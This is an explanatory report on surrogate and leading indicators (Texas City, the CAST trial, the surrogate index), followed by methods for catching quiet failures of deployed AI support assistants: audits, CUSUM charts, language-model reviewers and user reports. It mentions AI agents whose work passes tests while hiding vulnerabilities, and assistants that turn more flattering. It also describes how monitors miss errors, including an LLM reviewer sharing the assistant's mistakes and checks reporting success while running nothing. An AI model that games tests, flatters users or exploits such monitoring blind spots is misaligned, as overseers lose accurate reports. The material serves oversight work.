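The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), often called the Baker panel, concluded that reliance on injury rates had significantly limited BP's perception of the risk. BP had already acknowledged, after three incidents in 2000 at its complex in Grangemouth, Scotland, that injury figures could "provide a false sense of security". Texas City also had a more relevant measure, the number of leaks and other escapes of material, which rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. But according to Hopkins, half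 of most workers' bonus depended on cutting costs and only a tenth on safety, which BP measured by injuries.

The panel wanted BP to track process safety directly, with both leading and lagging indicators. Its main example of a leading indicator was the number of overdue inspections. It also recommended a lagging indicator that combined fires, explosions, hazardous releases and injuries from process accidents.

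Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) had already published a method for choosing such measures in *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), a guide known as HSG254. HSE advises a company to list what could go wrong and which controls should prevent it, then set two indicators for each important control. A lagging indicator shows when the control has failed to deliver its result, and a leading indicator comes from routine checks that people are doing what the control depends on. HSE calls this pairing "dual assurance".

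Hopkins objected that neither document used "leading" and "lagging" consistently. He showed that HSE's guide classifies the same measures differently depending on which part a reader follows.

| Measure | HSE's formal definition | Most of HSE's examples | HSE's distinction between inputs and outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of alarm tests done on time | Not covered | Leading | Leading |
| Share of alarms that fail a test | Leading | Leading | Lagging |
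| Number of alarms that fail in use | Lagging | Lagging | Lagging |

Hopkins thought it mattered little whether a measure was labeled "leading" or "lagging". It is more useful to ask whether the events happen often enough to give a meaningful rate. A refinery can go years without an explosion, so counting explosions won't show whether it is becoming safer, but counting hundreds of leaks a year can. Hopkins advised companies to count the harm itself where it is frequent, and otherwise to count the nearest frequent event that leads to it. For example, if Chinese coal mines doubled their safety audits and just as many miners died, the extra audits would not show that the mines had become safer.

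The Texas City figures support him. Between 2002 and 2004, BP's count of overdue inspections there, a "leading" indicator, fell from 2,105 to 1,788, while leaks, a "lagging" indicator, rose by 52%. The leaks were the clearer warning. The inspection counts are rough because they covered different equipment in different years, and almost 1,800 overdue inspections should have worried BP anyway. But a company can easily raise a count of safety activity without making anything safer. For example, it can shorten a training course and truthfully report that it trained more people.

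It makes physical sense that leaks would predict explosions, but none of this proves it, and explosions are too rare for a single refinery to test it. The Institution of Chemical Engineers warns that leading metrics "are also not predictive of the future". In process safety, "leading" mostly means that a measure tracks something early in the chain of events, whether or not it predicts what happens later.

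### Prentice's criterion and the drugs that killed patients

Medicine can test its early measures more directly, because trials can follow thousands of patients until some of them die. Researchers use the term "surrogate" for a measure that stands in for a slower outcome, as tumor size does for survival. In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict criterion for a valid surrogate. Once we know a patient's surrogate value, also knowing which treatment they received must not improve our prediction of the outcome.

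Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, write the criterion as

*Y* ⊥ *W* | *S*, *X*

where *Y* is the outcome, *W* the treatment, *S* the surrogate and *X* what was known about the person beforehand. The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and the bar means "given". Suppose two similar patients have tumors of the same size after treatment, but only one of them took the new drug. If tumor size meets the criterion, their chances of survival are the same. If the drug also damages the heart, their chances differ and tumor size is not a valid surrogate for that drug.

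A treatment can improve a surrogate that correlates with the outcome and still make the outcome worse, as the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) showed. In the 1980s doctors knew that heart attack survivors with frequent irregular heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. They also knew that the drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed those heartbeats, so many prescribed them. CAST included only patients whose irregular heartbeats had responded to a drug, and randomly assigned them to stay on it or take a placebo. Echt and colleagues reported in 1991 that, after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the two drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. The drugs had more than doubled the death rate, probably because they could also trigger fatal heart rhythms.

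Statisticians call it the "surrogate paradox" when a treatment improves a measure that correlates with a good outcome but makes the outcome itself worse. In CAST, the treatment did harm by a route that the measure didn't capture. The paradox can also arise when something else causes both the measure and the outcome. Improving the measure then does nothing for the outcome, and the treatment's side effects can make it worse.

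An early measure can rise while the later outcome falls even when the measure matters for everyone, if the treatment helps some people and harms others. Suppose 90% of a support desk's customers have trivial questions, and solving one makes a customer 1 percentage point more likely to stay. The other 10% are owed large refunds, and solving their problem makes them 50 points more likely to stay. A new assistant solves 5 points more of the trivial questions and 20 points fewer of the refund problems. The overall share of problems solved rises by 2.5 points, but the share of customers who stay falls by about 1 point.

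Prentice's criterion would rule out a surrogate in all these cases, but a company can't check it when it most needs to. The check requires data on the treatment, the surrogate and the outcome for the same people, so someone must already have waited for the outcome.

### How a surrogate index works

A company that can't wait may still have records of earlier customers whose outcomes it knows. Athey, Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang worked out how to combine such records with a new experiment, in work that the *Review of Economic Studies* published in 2026. Their method has four steps:

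1. In the past data, fit a model that predicts the long-term outcome from the early measures and people's background characteristics.
2. Run the new experiment and record the same early measures in both groups.
3. Use the model to predict the outcome of each participant. This prediction is the "surrogate index".
4. Subtract the average prediction in the control group from the average in the treatment group. The difference is the forecast of the long-term effect.

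The method needs three assumptions. The groups in the experiment must not differ systematically before treatment, which random assignment ensures. The early measures together must meet Prentice's criterion. And people with the same early measures and background must have the same average outcome in the old data as in the new experiment, which Athey and colleagues call "comparability". A company that used records from its human support staff to forecast the effect of an AI assistant would rely heavily on comparability.

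Using several early measures makes Prentice's criterion more plausible. Clicks on an advertisement may predict purchases when the advertisement is informative, but clickbait raises clicks without raising interest in the product. Also measuring the time people spend on the website would reduce the error. Companies may have hundreds of such measures, all noisy. Lal, Imbens and Hull (2026) propose combining them with a form of regression that limits the weight on each.

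Athey and colleagues tested their method on a California job-training program called GAIN, which researchers had evaluated with randomized trials in the late 1980s. In Riverside County, 4,405 welfare recipients were in the program and 1,040 in the control group. Over the next nine years, the program raised the average quarterly employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. Athey and colleagues set aside the long-term results from Riverside and tried to forecast them from the first few quarters. They built the model from 13,725 people in three other places, without using data on who had received training there.

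| Early data used | Effect on employment so far, in points | Forecast of nine-year effect, in points (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 4.9 | 1.1 (0.3) |
| 3 quarters | 10.4 | 4.2 (0.4) |
| 6 quarters | 11.7 | 6.1 (0.6) |
| 12 quarters | 10.8 | 6.5 (0.7) |
| Actual result after 36 quarters | 6.4 | |

With six quarters of data, the forecast was very close. The program's effect faded, so anyone who assumed the early effect would last would have overestimated the benefit by more than 80%. The earnings forecast was also good, at $239 a quarter compared with an actual $249.

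But the forecast from three quarters was a third too low, and its small standard error made it look precise. The standard error covers only chance variation, not any error from the method's assumptions being wrong. In 1990 nobody could have known from the early data alone that six quarters were enough and three were not, but Athey and colleagues could tell because they also had data for the other seven and a half years.

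They also tested the assumptions with six quarters of data. They found no significant violation of Prentice's criterion, but comparability failed. Employment among people in Riverside differed by about 1 point from employment among people elsewhere with the same early record. The forecast still held up, perhaps partly by luck. Without Prentice's criterion, the same data would have been consistent with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points, so almost all the precision came from an assumption that a real forecaster couldn't have checked.

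Athey and colleagues therefore suggest building a public library of surrogate indices that have matched long-term results in several studies. If six quarters of employment records predicted the long-term results of many training programs, they would be a reasonable basis for judging the next one. No such library exists yet for AI assistants.

### Forecasting whether customers will stay

Suppose the imaginary support desk wants to forecast retention, the share of customers who are still with the company a year later. Among past customers whose case nobody reopened within 7 days, 94% stayed. Among the others, 82% stayed. In a randomized trial, a new assistant lowers the share of cases that are not reopened from 85% to 80%. The predicted retention rates are

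old assistant: 0.85 × 94% + 0.15 × 82% = 92.2%

new assistant: 0.80 × 94% + 0.20 × 82% = 91.6%

The forecast is a 0.6 percentage point fall in retention, or 60 more lost customers in every 10,000. With a single yes-or-no measure, the forecast is the 12-point gap in retention multiplied by the 5-point change in the measure.

The forecast requires fewer customers as well as less time. By the usual statistical standards, the desk would need about 900 customers in each group to detect the 5-point change in reopened cases. To detect a 0.6-point change in retention directly, it would need about 32,000 in each group and a year's wait.

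The 12-point gap may exaggerate how much reopened cases matter. Customers with difficult problems are probably more likely both to reopen a case and to leave, whichever assistant they get. If the assistant's work accounts for only a third of the gap, the real fall is 0.2 points. The forecast would then be too large but in the right direction.

It can do worse if customers give up without reopening their case. Suppose the 85% of cases that stayed closed with the old assistant were made up of 80% where the problem was solved and 5% where the customer gave up. If 95% of customers in the first group and 78% in the second stayed with the company, the average is the 94% in the company's records. The table shows what happens if the new assistant makes more customers give up.

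| | Old assistant | New assistant, as forecast | More customers give up | Many give up and few reopen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 80% | 75.3% | 65% | 70% |
| Gave up | 5% | 4.7% | 15% | 20% |
| Reopened | 15% | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Forecast retention | 92.2% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 92.8% |
| Actual retention | 92.2% | 91.6% | 89.9% | 90.3% |

In the third column of figures, the trial gives the same results as above, so the forecast is again a fall of 0.6 points. The real fall is about 2.4 points, four times as large. In the last column, the share of cases that stay closed rises to 90%, perhaps because the company has hidden the button for reopening a case. The desk forecasts that retention will rise by 0.6 points, but it falls by 1.9. This is the surrogate paradox, and a manager with a target for reopened cases would have a reason to cause it (an instance of Goodhart's law).

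The cases in the last column violate Prentice's criterion. Among customers whose case stayed closed, 94% remained with the company under the old assistant, compared with 91% under the new one. The same measure now corresponds to a lower retention rate, and the 7-day figures don't show this change.

The desk could fix the forecast by adding an early measure that distinguishes solved problems from abandoned ones, such as whether the refund arrived. The forecast would then be 90.3% in the last column, as long as customers who give up on the new assistant are as likely to stay as those who gave up on the old one. If they are angrier, the forecast will again be too optimistic.

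### What a company can learn from many experiments

Large online platforms run more than 10,000 experiments a year, so they can check whether changes that improved an early measure later improved retention. This is more useful than knowing whether customers who scored well on the measure tended to stay. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a workshop where 26 experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities compared their experience.

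Most of them thought that early and late effects rarely had opposite signs. At Netflix, for example, researchers reviewed 200 experiments and found that the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of them. This supports using early measures, though two months is not very long. Agreement on decisions is also an easy standard to meet. If a company launched only 10 of 200 changes, a rule that rejected everything would agree with its decisions 95% of the time.

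Reversals were more common in some kinds of experiment, including those that changed the quality of content. Facebook stopped using some of its quality signals, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month, those users saw about 0.4% more posts and were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, viewing time was down by 0.5% after three weeks but higher than in the comparison group after three months. The bug that raised searches at Bing was also a quality problem. An AI assistant that becomes more flattering or more confident also changes the quality of its content, so the early results of such a change may be more likely to reverse.

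A company with an archive of experiments can also compare possible proxies. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, developed a method at Google and tested it on 307 experiments with a recommendation system. They define the quality of a proxy as the correlation between its measured effect in a new experiment and the true long-term effect:

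quality = *r* / √(1 + *n*/*v*)

Here *r* is the correlation, across experiments, between the true effects on the proxy and on the outcome, *n* is the noise in the new experiment, and *v* is how much the true effects on the proxy vary between experiments. A proxy therefore needs to track the outcome and respond clearly enough for the experiment to detect the change.

The best proxy depends on the size of the experiment, because a larger one has less noise. The table compares two invented proxies.

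| Proxy | Quality in a small experiment | Quality with 100 times as many users |
|---|---|---|
| Tracks the outcome closely but is noisy (*r* = 0.9, *n*/*v* = 8) | 0.30 | 0.87 |
| Tracks it loosely but is steady (*r* = 0.5, *n*/*v* = 0.56) | 0.40 | 0.50 |

A small company that copies a large platform's favorite metric may therefore choose badly, even if the metric works well for the platform.

Estimating *r* is difficult because chance affects the proxy and the outcome together. Suppose a desk repeatedly splits its customers at random and gives both groups the same assistant. When one group happens to contain more loyal customers, it will probably have fewer reopened cases and higher retention. Over many splits, the two measures will be correlated even though both groups always had the same assistant.

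The usual remedy is to estimate this shared error and subtract it. Provenzano (2026), in *The Noise Is the Signal*, found that this can make the choice of proxy worse. The study used 262 experiments and 69 proxies at the online fashion retailer Zalando. In simulations based on them, a simple comparison with no correction put two proxies in the right order 82% of the time. The rate fell to 64% with the most aggressive correction and rose to 85% with a mild one that adjusted only for noise in the proxy. The shared error was useful because measures that were closely linked among individual customers also tended to be the better proxies. The study covers only one company, and on real experiments the methods ranked in the same order as in the simulations, but none of the differences between them was statistically significant.

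Provenzano's figures also show that even a large archive of experiments may contain little information. Chance accounted for about nine-tenths of the variation in the measured long-term effects. A few experiments had so much influence that, for a typical proxy, all 262 provided only about as much information as ten.

According to Sigerson and colleagues, companies usually stop experiments that are going badly, so an archive of experiments has less evidence about what early harm leads to. Lessons from one kind of change also may not apply to another. For example, if a platform finds that people who are active after 7 days are also active after 60, a team might start sending a notification every seventh day, which would raise the early figure without making anyone more likely to stay.

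### What one deployment cannot establish

A company that installs a single AI assistant has no archive of past experiments. If its experiment eventually shows that the share of cases not reopened fell by 5 points and retention by 0.6, the company can't tell from that one pair of numbers whether the two effects were related or whether the next change will follow the same ratio. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) describes a way to estimate long-term effects without an early surrogate, but that method also requires a large pool of experiments.

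The company can still forecast from its past customers, as in the retention example. But experts at the workshop expected such forecasts to be biased, because people who are active early differ in many ways from people who are not. In a 21-month advertising experiment at the music service Pandora, several methods based on past data gave wrong estimates of the long-term effect, sometimes with the wrong sign. The experts also warned that simple early measures can perform poorly when a company launches a new product or radically changes an existing one. Replacing human staff with an AI assistant is at least as large a change as most of those in the platforms' archives.

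One long experiment is still useful because it can show that a forecast was wrong. The company can keep some randomly chosen customers on the old service for a year and compare retention. If it forecast a fall of 0.6 points and finds a fall of 2.4, it should stop trusting the share of reopened cases as an early measure. If the forecast was right, the company has some reason to trust the measure for similar changes, but less for a new model that fails in different ways.

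Small companies may not be able to do even this. With 1,500 customers in each group, the margin of error on the difference in retention is about 2 points either way. The company could wait the full year and still not know whether retention had fallen by the forecast 0.6 points.

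## How to detect a quiet failure before outcome data arrive

Early measures such as reopened cases may be misleading, but a support desk can also look for failures directly by checking answers, following up with customers or comparing the new assistant with the old one. The table compares seven methods and gives a rough time for each at a desk that handles 10,000 contacts a week.

| Method | What it catches best | How soon | Main cost | Blind spot |
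|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random audit sample, checked against the facts | Wrong answers that nobody noticed | One to several weeks | Reviewers' time | Rare harms |
| Test cases with known answers | Old faults that an update brings back | Before launch | Writing and updating the cases | Questions nobody thought to include |
| Follow-up questions | Promises the company didn't keep | Two to four weeks | Customers' patience | People who don't reply or still don't know |
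| Repeat contact through any channel | Problems that come back | Days | Matching records | People who gave up |
| A group kept on the old service | Harm that nobody predicted | Weeks to a year | Running two versions | Faults that both versions share |
| Language-model review of transcripts | Known kinds of error, across every conversation | Hours | Computing, plus human checks | Mistakes the reviewer shares, and anything outside the transcript |
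| Structured reports from staff and affected people | New kinds of failure | Hours to months | Investigating the reports | People who don't report or don't know they were harmed |

Suppose an update makes the assistant tell customers that refunds arrive within five days, when they take 30. A test case about refund times would catch this before launch, if the desk had one. Reviewers who compare a random sample of answers with the refund policy could find it in the first week. Repeat contacts would rise from the sixth day, and customers asked after two weeks would report that the money hadn't arrived. A language model reviewing the transcripts might miss the error if it relied on the same faulty help page as the assistant.

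### Following customers after the conversation

Counting repeat contacts takes little work because the desk already has most of the records. CX Network's *Your AI dashboards are lying to you* recommends comparing the count with the containment rate after each new release. If both rise, the assistant may be keeping customers away from staff without solving their problems. The desk has to match calls, emails and chats to the same customer, or it will miss people who get a wrong answer in the chat and then phone.

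Repeat contacts can be a weak signal, though. At T-Tech, about 40% of contacts led to another within five days. If an update causes 200 more harmful errors a week and half of those customers come back, weekly repeat contacts rise from about 4,000 to 4,100, but chance alone can move that count by about 100 either way. Counting only second contacts about the same problem would make the increase easier to see.

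The desk can also ask customers later whether the refund has arrived, and check its payment records for those who don't reply.

Keeping some randomly chosen customers on the old version helps distinguish the effects of an update from those of a price rise or a busy season. The size of this group determines how soon a difference shows. Suppose the update raises the rate of repeat contacts from 40% to 43%. If 5% of contacts stay on the old version, the desk needs four or five weeks to detect the difference reliably. If half do, it needs about one week, but half the customers then miss any improvement the update brings. A company that has just fixed a dangerous fault shouldn't withhold the fix from anyone for a comparison.

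### Checking 200 random cases a week

An audit sample is a set of cases that a reviewer checks against the facts, whether or not anyone complained. Software should pick the cases at random, since reviewers might avoid long or confusing ones. The reviewer reads the conversation, looks up the rules and the customer's account, and records whether the assistant made a harmful error. At six minutes a case and $40 an hour, checking 200 cases a week takes 20 hours and costs $800.

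Suppose that 2% of the desk's contacts normally contain a harmful error, and an update raises this to 4%. The reviewers will find four errors in an average week before the update and eight after it. Because the numbers vary by chance, the desk needs a threshold high enough to avoid constant false alarms. If it sounds the alarm at nine or more errors, the binomial distribution gives these results:

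- Without any change, a false alarm occurs in about 2% of weeks, or roughly once a year.
- After the update, the alarm sounds with a probability of about 41% each week.
- The average wait for the alarm is 1/0.41, or about two and a half weeks.

During that wait, the update causes about 500 extra harmful errors. If the desk relied on a quarterly report instead, the update would cause 2,600. The wait can also be longer than average, with a 12% chance that the alarm stays silent for the first four weeks. With a smaller sample of 100 cases a week and an alarm at six errors, false alarms are about as rare, but the average wait almost doubles to 4.7 weeks.

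These figures assume that reviewers notice every harmful error. If they notice only 70%, the weekly chance of catching the change falls from 41% to 11%, and the average wait rises to nine weeks unless the desk lowers its threshold. The desk can estimate the share reviewers notice by slipping cases with known errors into the sample and counting how many they find.

### Adding up the evidence from several weeks

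A weekly threshold wastes information. If reviewers find eight errors three weeks in a row, the alarm never sounds, even though they normally find four. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart solves this problem by keeping a running total of the excess:

new total = max(0, old total + this week's errors − 6)

The desk sounds the alarm when the total reaches 4. Two consecutive weeks with eight errors each bring the total to 2 and then 4, so the alarm sounds in the second week. The total never falls below zero, so a long run of good weeks can't delay the alarm when the assistant gets worse.

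The 6 comes from a formula in Crowder (2023), in *Statistical Framework for Planning a Shelf Life Program with Binary Performance Data*, a report from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. If *p*₀ is the normal error rate and *p*₁ the rate the desk wants to detect, the amount to subtract for each case is

*r* = ln[(1 − *p*₀)/(1 − *p*₁)] / ln[*p*₁(1 − *p*₀)/(*p*₀(1 − *p*₁))].

With rates of 2% and 4%, *r* is about 0.029, or 5.8 per 200 cases. The table rounds this to 6 and compares two weekly thresholds with two CUSUM charts.

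| Alarm rule | Average time between false alarms | Average wait after the update |
|---|---|---|
| 9 or more errors in one week | 50 weeks | 2.5 weeks |
| CUSUM total of 4 or more | 86 weeks | 2.6 weeks |
| 10 or more errors in one week | 134 weeks | 3.6 weeks |
| CUSUM total of 5 or more | About 190 weeks | 3.1 weeks |

The first CUSUM chart has far fewer false alarms than the threshold of nine errors and almost the same wait. The second chart has fewer false alarms and a shorter wait than the threshold of ten errors.

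The desk could also update its chart after every case rather than every week. Crowder designed such a chart for an expensive electronic part with a normal failure rate of 0.5%. It signals an alarm after four failures within about 95 parts. When Crowder applied it to past production records, it flagged a stretch where four of 61 parts had failed, though that problem did not persist. The production line now uses the chart. The chart is much slower to detect small changes. If the failure rate doubled to 1%, it would need a median of 881 parts to signal an alarm, and the support desk would take more than four weeks to audit that many cases.

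To use a CUSUM chart, the desk needs to know its normal error rate, and that rate needs to be stable. If customers ask harder questions in tax season, the alarm may sound even though the assistant hasn't changed. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists other possible sources of drift, including the model, the documents it retrieves, its tools and its refusal policy. An alarm doesn't identify the cause, so the desk has to investigate.

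The most obvious objection to this checking is its cost. Auditing 200 cases a week costs $41,600 a year. If one bad update a year would otherwise go unnoticed for 13 weeks, catching it after 2.6 weeks prevents about 2,080 harmful errors. The audits then pay for themselves if each error costs at least $20. The objection is much stronger for small organizations. For a desk with 500 contacts a week, the same audits prevent only 104 errors, so each error would have to cost at least $400 for the audits to break even.

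*Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) proposes that organizations with hundreds of AI uses centrally monitor the abilities those uses share, instead of checking each use separately. This reduces the work and makes rare errors easier to recognize, but a central team may respond more slowly to each department's needs.

### Harms too rare for a random sample

Suppose one contact in 10,000 leads to a severe harm, such as the assistant closing the wrong person's account. The desk would have about one case a week, but a weekly random sample of 200 contacts would include one only about once a year. Even if the rate rose fivefold, reviewers would find one about every ten weeks. *Choosing parameter values for a geometric CUSUM chart* extends its design rules to baseline rates as low as 1 in 10,000, but a better chart can't make up for so few cases.

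The desk needs to review the conversations where harm is likely. Software could select every conversation in which the assistant closed an account, changed bank details or discussed a large debt. If this selected 200 conversations a week and included 80% of the severe harms, reviewers would find an average of 0.8 of them a week instead of 0.02. If the desk set its alarm at four in a week, it would get a false alarm about once in two years and would detect a fivefold increase in less than two weeks on average. For the worst harms, one confirmed case should be enough to start an investigation.

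Targeted checks miss severe harm in conversations that nobody thought to select. A desk with a tight budget could reduce its random sample to pay for these checks, but it shouldn't drop the sample, because reviewers might find a kind of harm there that the software should look for next.

### What automated checks miss

Software teams usually protect themselves with test cases that have known answers. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a small, manual trial that reran fixed tasks on several versions of Anthropic's Claude. One version wrote JavaScript when the task required Python, and others failed tasks involving structured data. An overall correctness score could have hidden these faults, because tasks involving databases and authentication stayed stable. One model also passed every test of a database function one day and failed a security test the next. The provider may have changed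 the model without notice, but language models can also answer the same request differently by chance.

Work can pass its tests and still be unsound. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 1,030 records of AI agents working on security-related tasks and confirmed 170 silent failures that standard checks had missed.

The personal-assistant system that Wu studied had 827 checks on top of its thousands of tests. Wu reviewed 15 of its 22 silent incidents and found that the existing checks could have fully prevented none of them and given partial warning of two. In 12 cases, the checks had failed because nobody had thought to look for that kind of problem. Checks that Wu added afterward would block 13 of the 15 from recurring.

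For months, 67 of the automated checks ran empty instructions and reported success every time. The remedy was to deliberately cause the fault each check should detect and see whether it raised an alarm. Wu also spent 30 minutes a week reading the system's output as a user would, which continued to find more silent failures than the automated checks did.

*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) describes an attempt to automate that reading. Simple rules first check the text for signs of known failures, such as error codes in a news digest. If a rule finds something, a language model reviews the text, and the system discards any failure the model reports without an exact quote. The rules caught all six examples of known failures and raised no false alarms on four sound examples, but they missed all four examples of new kinds of failure.

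The reviewer also couldn't have caught 16 of the 24 past incidents, because they had left nothing in the messages for it to read, for instance when a scheduled job had never run. It raised no alarms in 12 days of live use. Wu had promised in advance not to present a period without alarms as a success, and so reported the reviewer's live accuracy as undefined.

The reviewer had ten silent failures of its own during the project, and its normal operation caught none of them. Once it received only the first 2,000 characters of a document and confidently reported that the document had been cut short. The setting that was supposed to make its verdicts take effect was also not connected, so turning it on would have changed nothing. The study covers one small system with very few test cases, and Wu and Claude both built and evaluated the reviewer. That arrangement would bias the results in the reviewer's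 favor, but they are mostly unfavorable.

A language model can still be a useful reviewer because it can read all 10,000 conversations instead of 200. The main danger is that it shares the assistant's mistakes. Suppose the reviewer catches 70% of the usual harmful errors but only 10% of those added by the update, because both models rely on the same incorrect page. When the true rate doubles from 2% to 4%, the reviewer's count rises only from 140 to 160 a week, which could easily be due to chance. Using a different company's model may help, but not if both models read the incorrect page.

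The desk can correct some of this by having people check a random sample of the conversations the model reviewed. Suppose the model flags errors in 5% of all conversations. In a sample of 200, it flags 12 (6%), while people find errors in 10 (5%). The model overstates the error rate in the sample by one percentage point, and subtracting that from 5% gives an estimate of 4% for all conversations.

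*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tested a method that also combines many model labels with a few human ones. On standard question-answering tests, the method raised an alarm sooner than human labels alone, especially when the labeling model was accurate. A labeling model that misses most of the new errors would therefore save much less time.

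### Reports from staff and affected people

Staff who correct the assistant's answers often learn about a fault before anyone else. The desk can give them a button that records the conversation, the error and the harm it could have caused. The desk can also count how often they correct the assistant, which reveals problems they are too busy to report.

Few users report problems, however. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied doctors' written feedback on an AI scribe in a large US hospital system. Doctors commented on 467 of 50,123 visits, or 0.93%. Of the 470 doctors, 415 never commented, and one wrote 151 of the comments. The feedback still revealed serious problems, and 72 reports were about medication errors such as wrong doses. But it couldn't show how common those errors were, since a doctor may correct a note without reporting the error. A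 group of reports about sleep medicine seemed to come mainly from one specialist, so it doesn't prove that the scribe was worse in that field.

In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) propose letting anyone affected by a particular AI system, including people who never used it, report a bad experience. An administrator would combine the reports over time and act when they formed a pattern. The administrator could be the developer, a client such as a hospital, or an outside body such as a regulator.

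Combining the reports matters because one complaint rarely proves that a system has a general fault. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes complaints to banks, which must respond to each one, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or new law that resulted from patterns in them. Analysts of reports to VAERS, the US vaccine reporting system, look for side effects that people report unusually often, and have discovered several.

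The paper acknowledges weaknesses in its proposal. Reports may be biased or malicious, and people may find reporting too much trouble or not know that they can. A developer that runs the reporting system can ignore or conceal the results. An outside organization is more independent, but it may run out of money and can't change the AI itself. The paper found no such system in mainstream use for AI, so it offers no evidence that one would work.

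Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, developed a statistical test for part of this job. It compares a group's share of the reports with its share of the population. Suppose customers who write in other languages make up 10% of a desk's customers but 17.5% of its reports, which is 1.75 times their share. If they report each harm at most 1.25 times as readily as the average customer, their risk of harm is at least

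1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4 times the average.

If they might report twice as readily, the same data no longer show any extra risk. If they report half as readily, their true risk is 3.5 times the average. The desk can't tell from the reports alone which assumption is right, so it would have to audit a sample of that group's cases.

### Has monitoring caught failures early?

There is little field evidence that monitoring AI systems catches quiet failures early. No published case seems to show a random audit or a CUSUM chart revealing one in a customer-facing AI system before its outcomes were known. The best evidence from real deployments is for user reports, such as the complaints that helped Anthropic find its bugs in 2025.

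*End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes how users' comments exposed faults in Hyperscribe, an AI agent in medical-record software. Clinicians sent in more than 107 comments over about three months in 2025. The developers investigated them and fixed some of the faults, in one case by changing the agent's instructions so that it would distinguish past medication orders from current ones. They also began a longer investigation into why data had crossed from one patient to another. It isn't known how long the faults had existed or whether they had already harmed anyone.

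Older evidence comes from medicine, where a team at Imperial College London has used CUSUM charts since 2007 to monitor deaths in English hospitals across 122 diagnoses and procedures. According to *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*, the team's alerts were critical in triggering the first investigation into Stafford Hospital, which found severe failings in emergency care. The alerts helped protect later patients, but the charts could detect a pattern only after deaths had occurred. *National hospital mortality surveillance system* found no published research on what hospitals did in response to similar commercial tools.

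Dai, Gradu and colleagues applied their test to reports in VAERS of myocarditis, a heart inflammation, after COVID-19 vaccination. With the reports in their original order, the test would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 34 to 111 reports, between February 22 and April 20, 2021, depending on its settings. Researchers identified young men as the most affected group only in later studies. But the test's designers already knew which side effect to examine. A health agency watching hundreds of possible side effects would have had many more chances of a false alarm.

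### What should happen after an alarm

The desk should write down the error threshold at which it will act before it sees the results of an update, because a team that wants to keep the update will find reasons to call nine errors a coincidence. Wu likewise set the conditions for giving the automated reviewer authority before examining its trial results. Setting a rule in advance also makes it easier to keep a general promise like OpenAI's to let qualitative warnings block a launch.

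The rule should name a person who can pause the assistant without permission from the team that built it. The pause can be limited to the type of contact where the faults occur. If that is refunds, and refunds make up a tenth of contacts, the desk can send those 1,000 contacts a week to staff. At $6 per contact for staff and $1 for the assistant, this costs an extra $5,000 a week. If it prevents 200 harmful errors a week, it is worthwhile when each error costs more than $25. The desk should also search past transcripts for the same mistake and contact the customers who received it, because a pause doesn't help them.

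If most alarms were false, staff would have good reason to doubt them and would soon stop paying attention. If the desk watches 20 indicators and each has a 2% chance of a false alarm every week, it will have about 21 false alarms a year. If it also has two real alarms that year, more than nine in ten will be false.

A second sample can prevent most unnecessary pauses. After an alarm from the first CUSUM chart, the desk could immediately check another 200 cases and pause the assistant if it finds seven or more errors. False alarms would then cause a pause only about once in 15 years, while 69% of real alarms after the update would cause one immediately. The second sample would miss the other 31%, so the desk should keep monitoring the assistant even if it finds fewer than seven errors. If the alarm involves a severe harm, the desk should pause the assistant before checking more cases.

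Legal duties leave most of these choices to the organization. A US government memorandum, M-25-21, requires federal agencies to monitor high-impact AI for harmful effects as well as performance. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyze data on how the systems perform throughout their lifetime. Both come close to requiring outcome evidence, but neither specifies how many cases to check or the error rate at which a system must stop. A refund assistant would probably not be covered by either.

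Official guidance on methods is also limited. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, found that best practices and validated methods were still at an early stage. There was no settled answer on how often to monitor or how to balance automated and human checks.

The audit result can become a target too. If managers earn a bonus for keeping harmful errors below 2%, reviewers may mark doubtful answers as correct, and developers may tune the assistant to the known test cases. The desk can make this harder by having reviewers report to a different manager and by keeping some test cases secret. It should also compare the audits with real outcomes every few months. For example, it could check 200 cases that reviewers marked as correct three months earlier to see whether the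 refunds arrived and the accounts still work. If 20 of those customers never got what the assistant promised, the audits are missing failures, even if the reported error rate is low.
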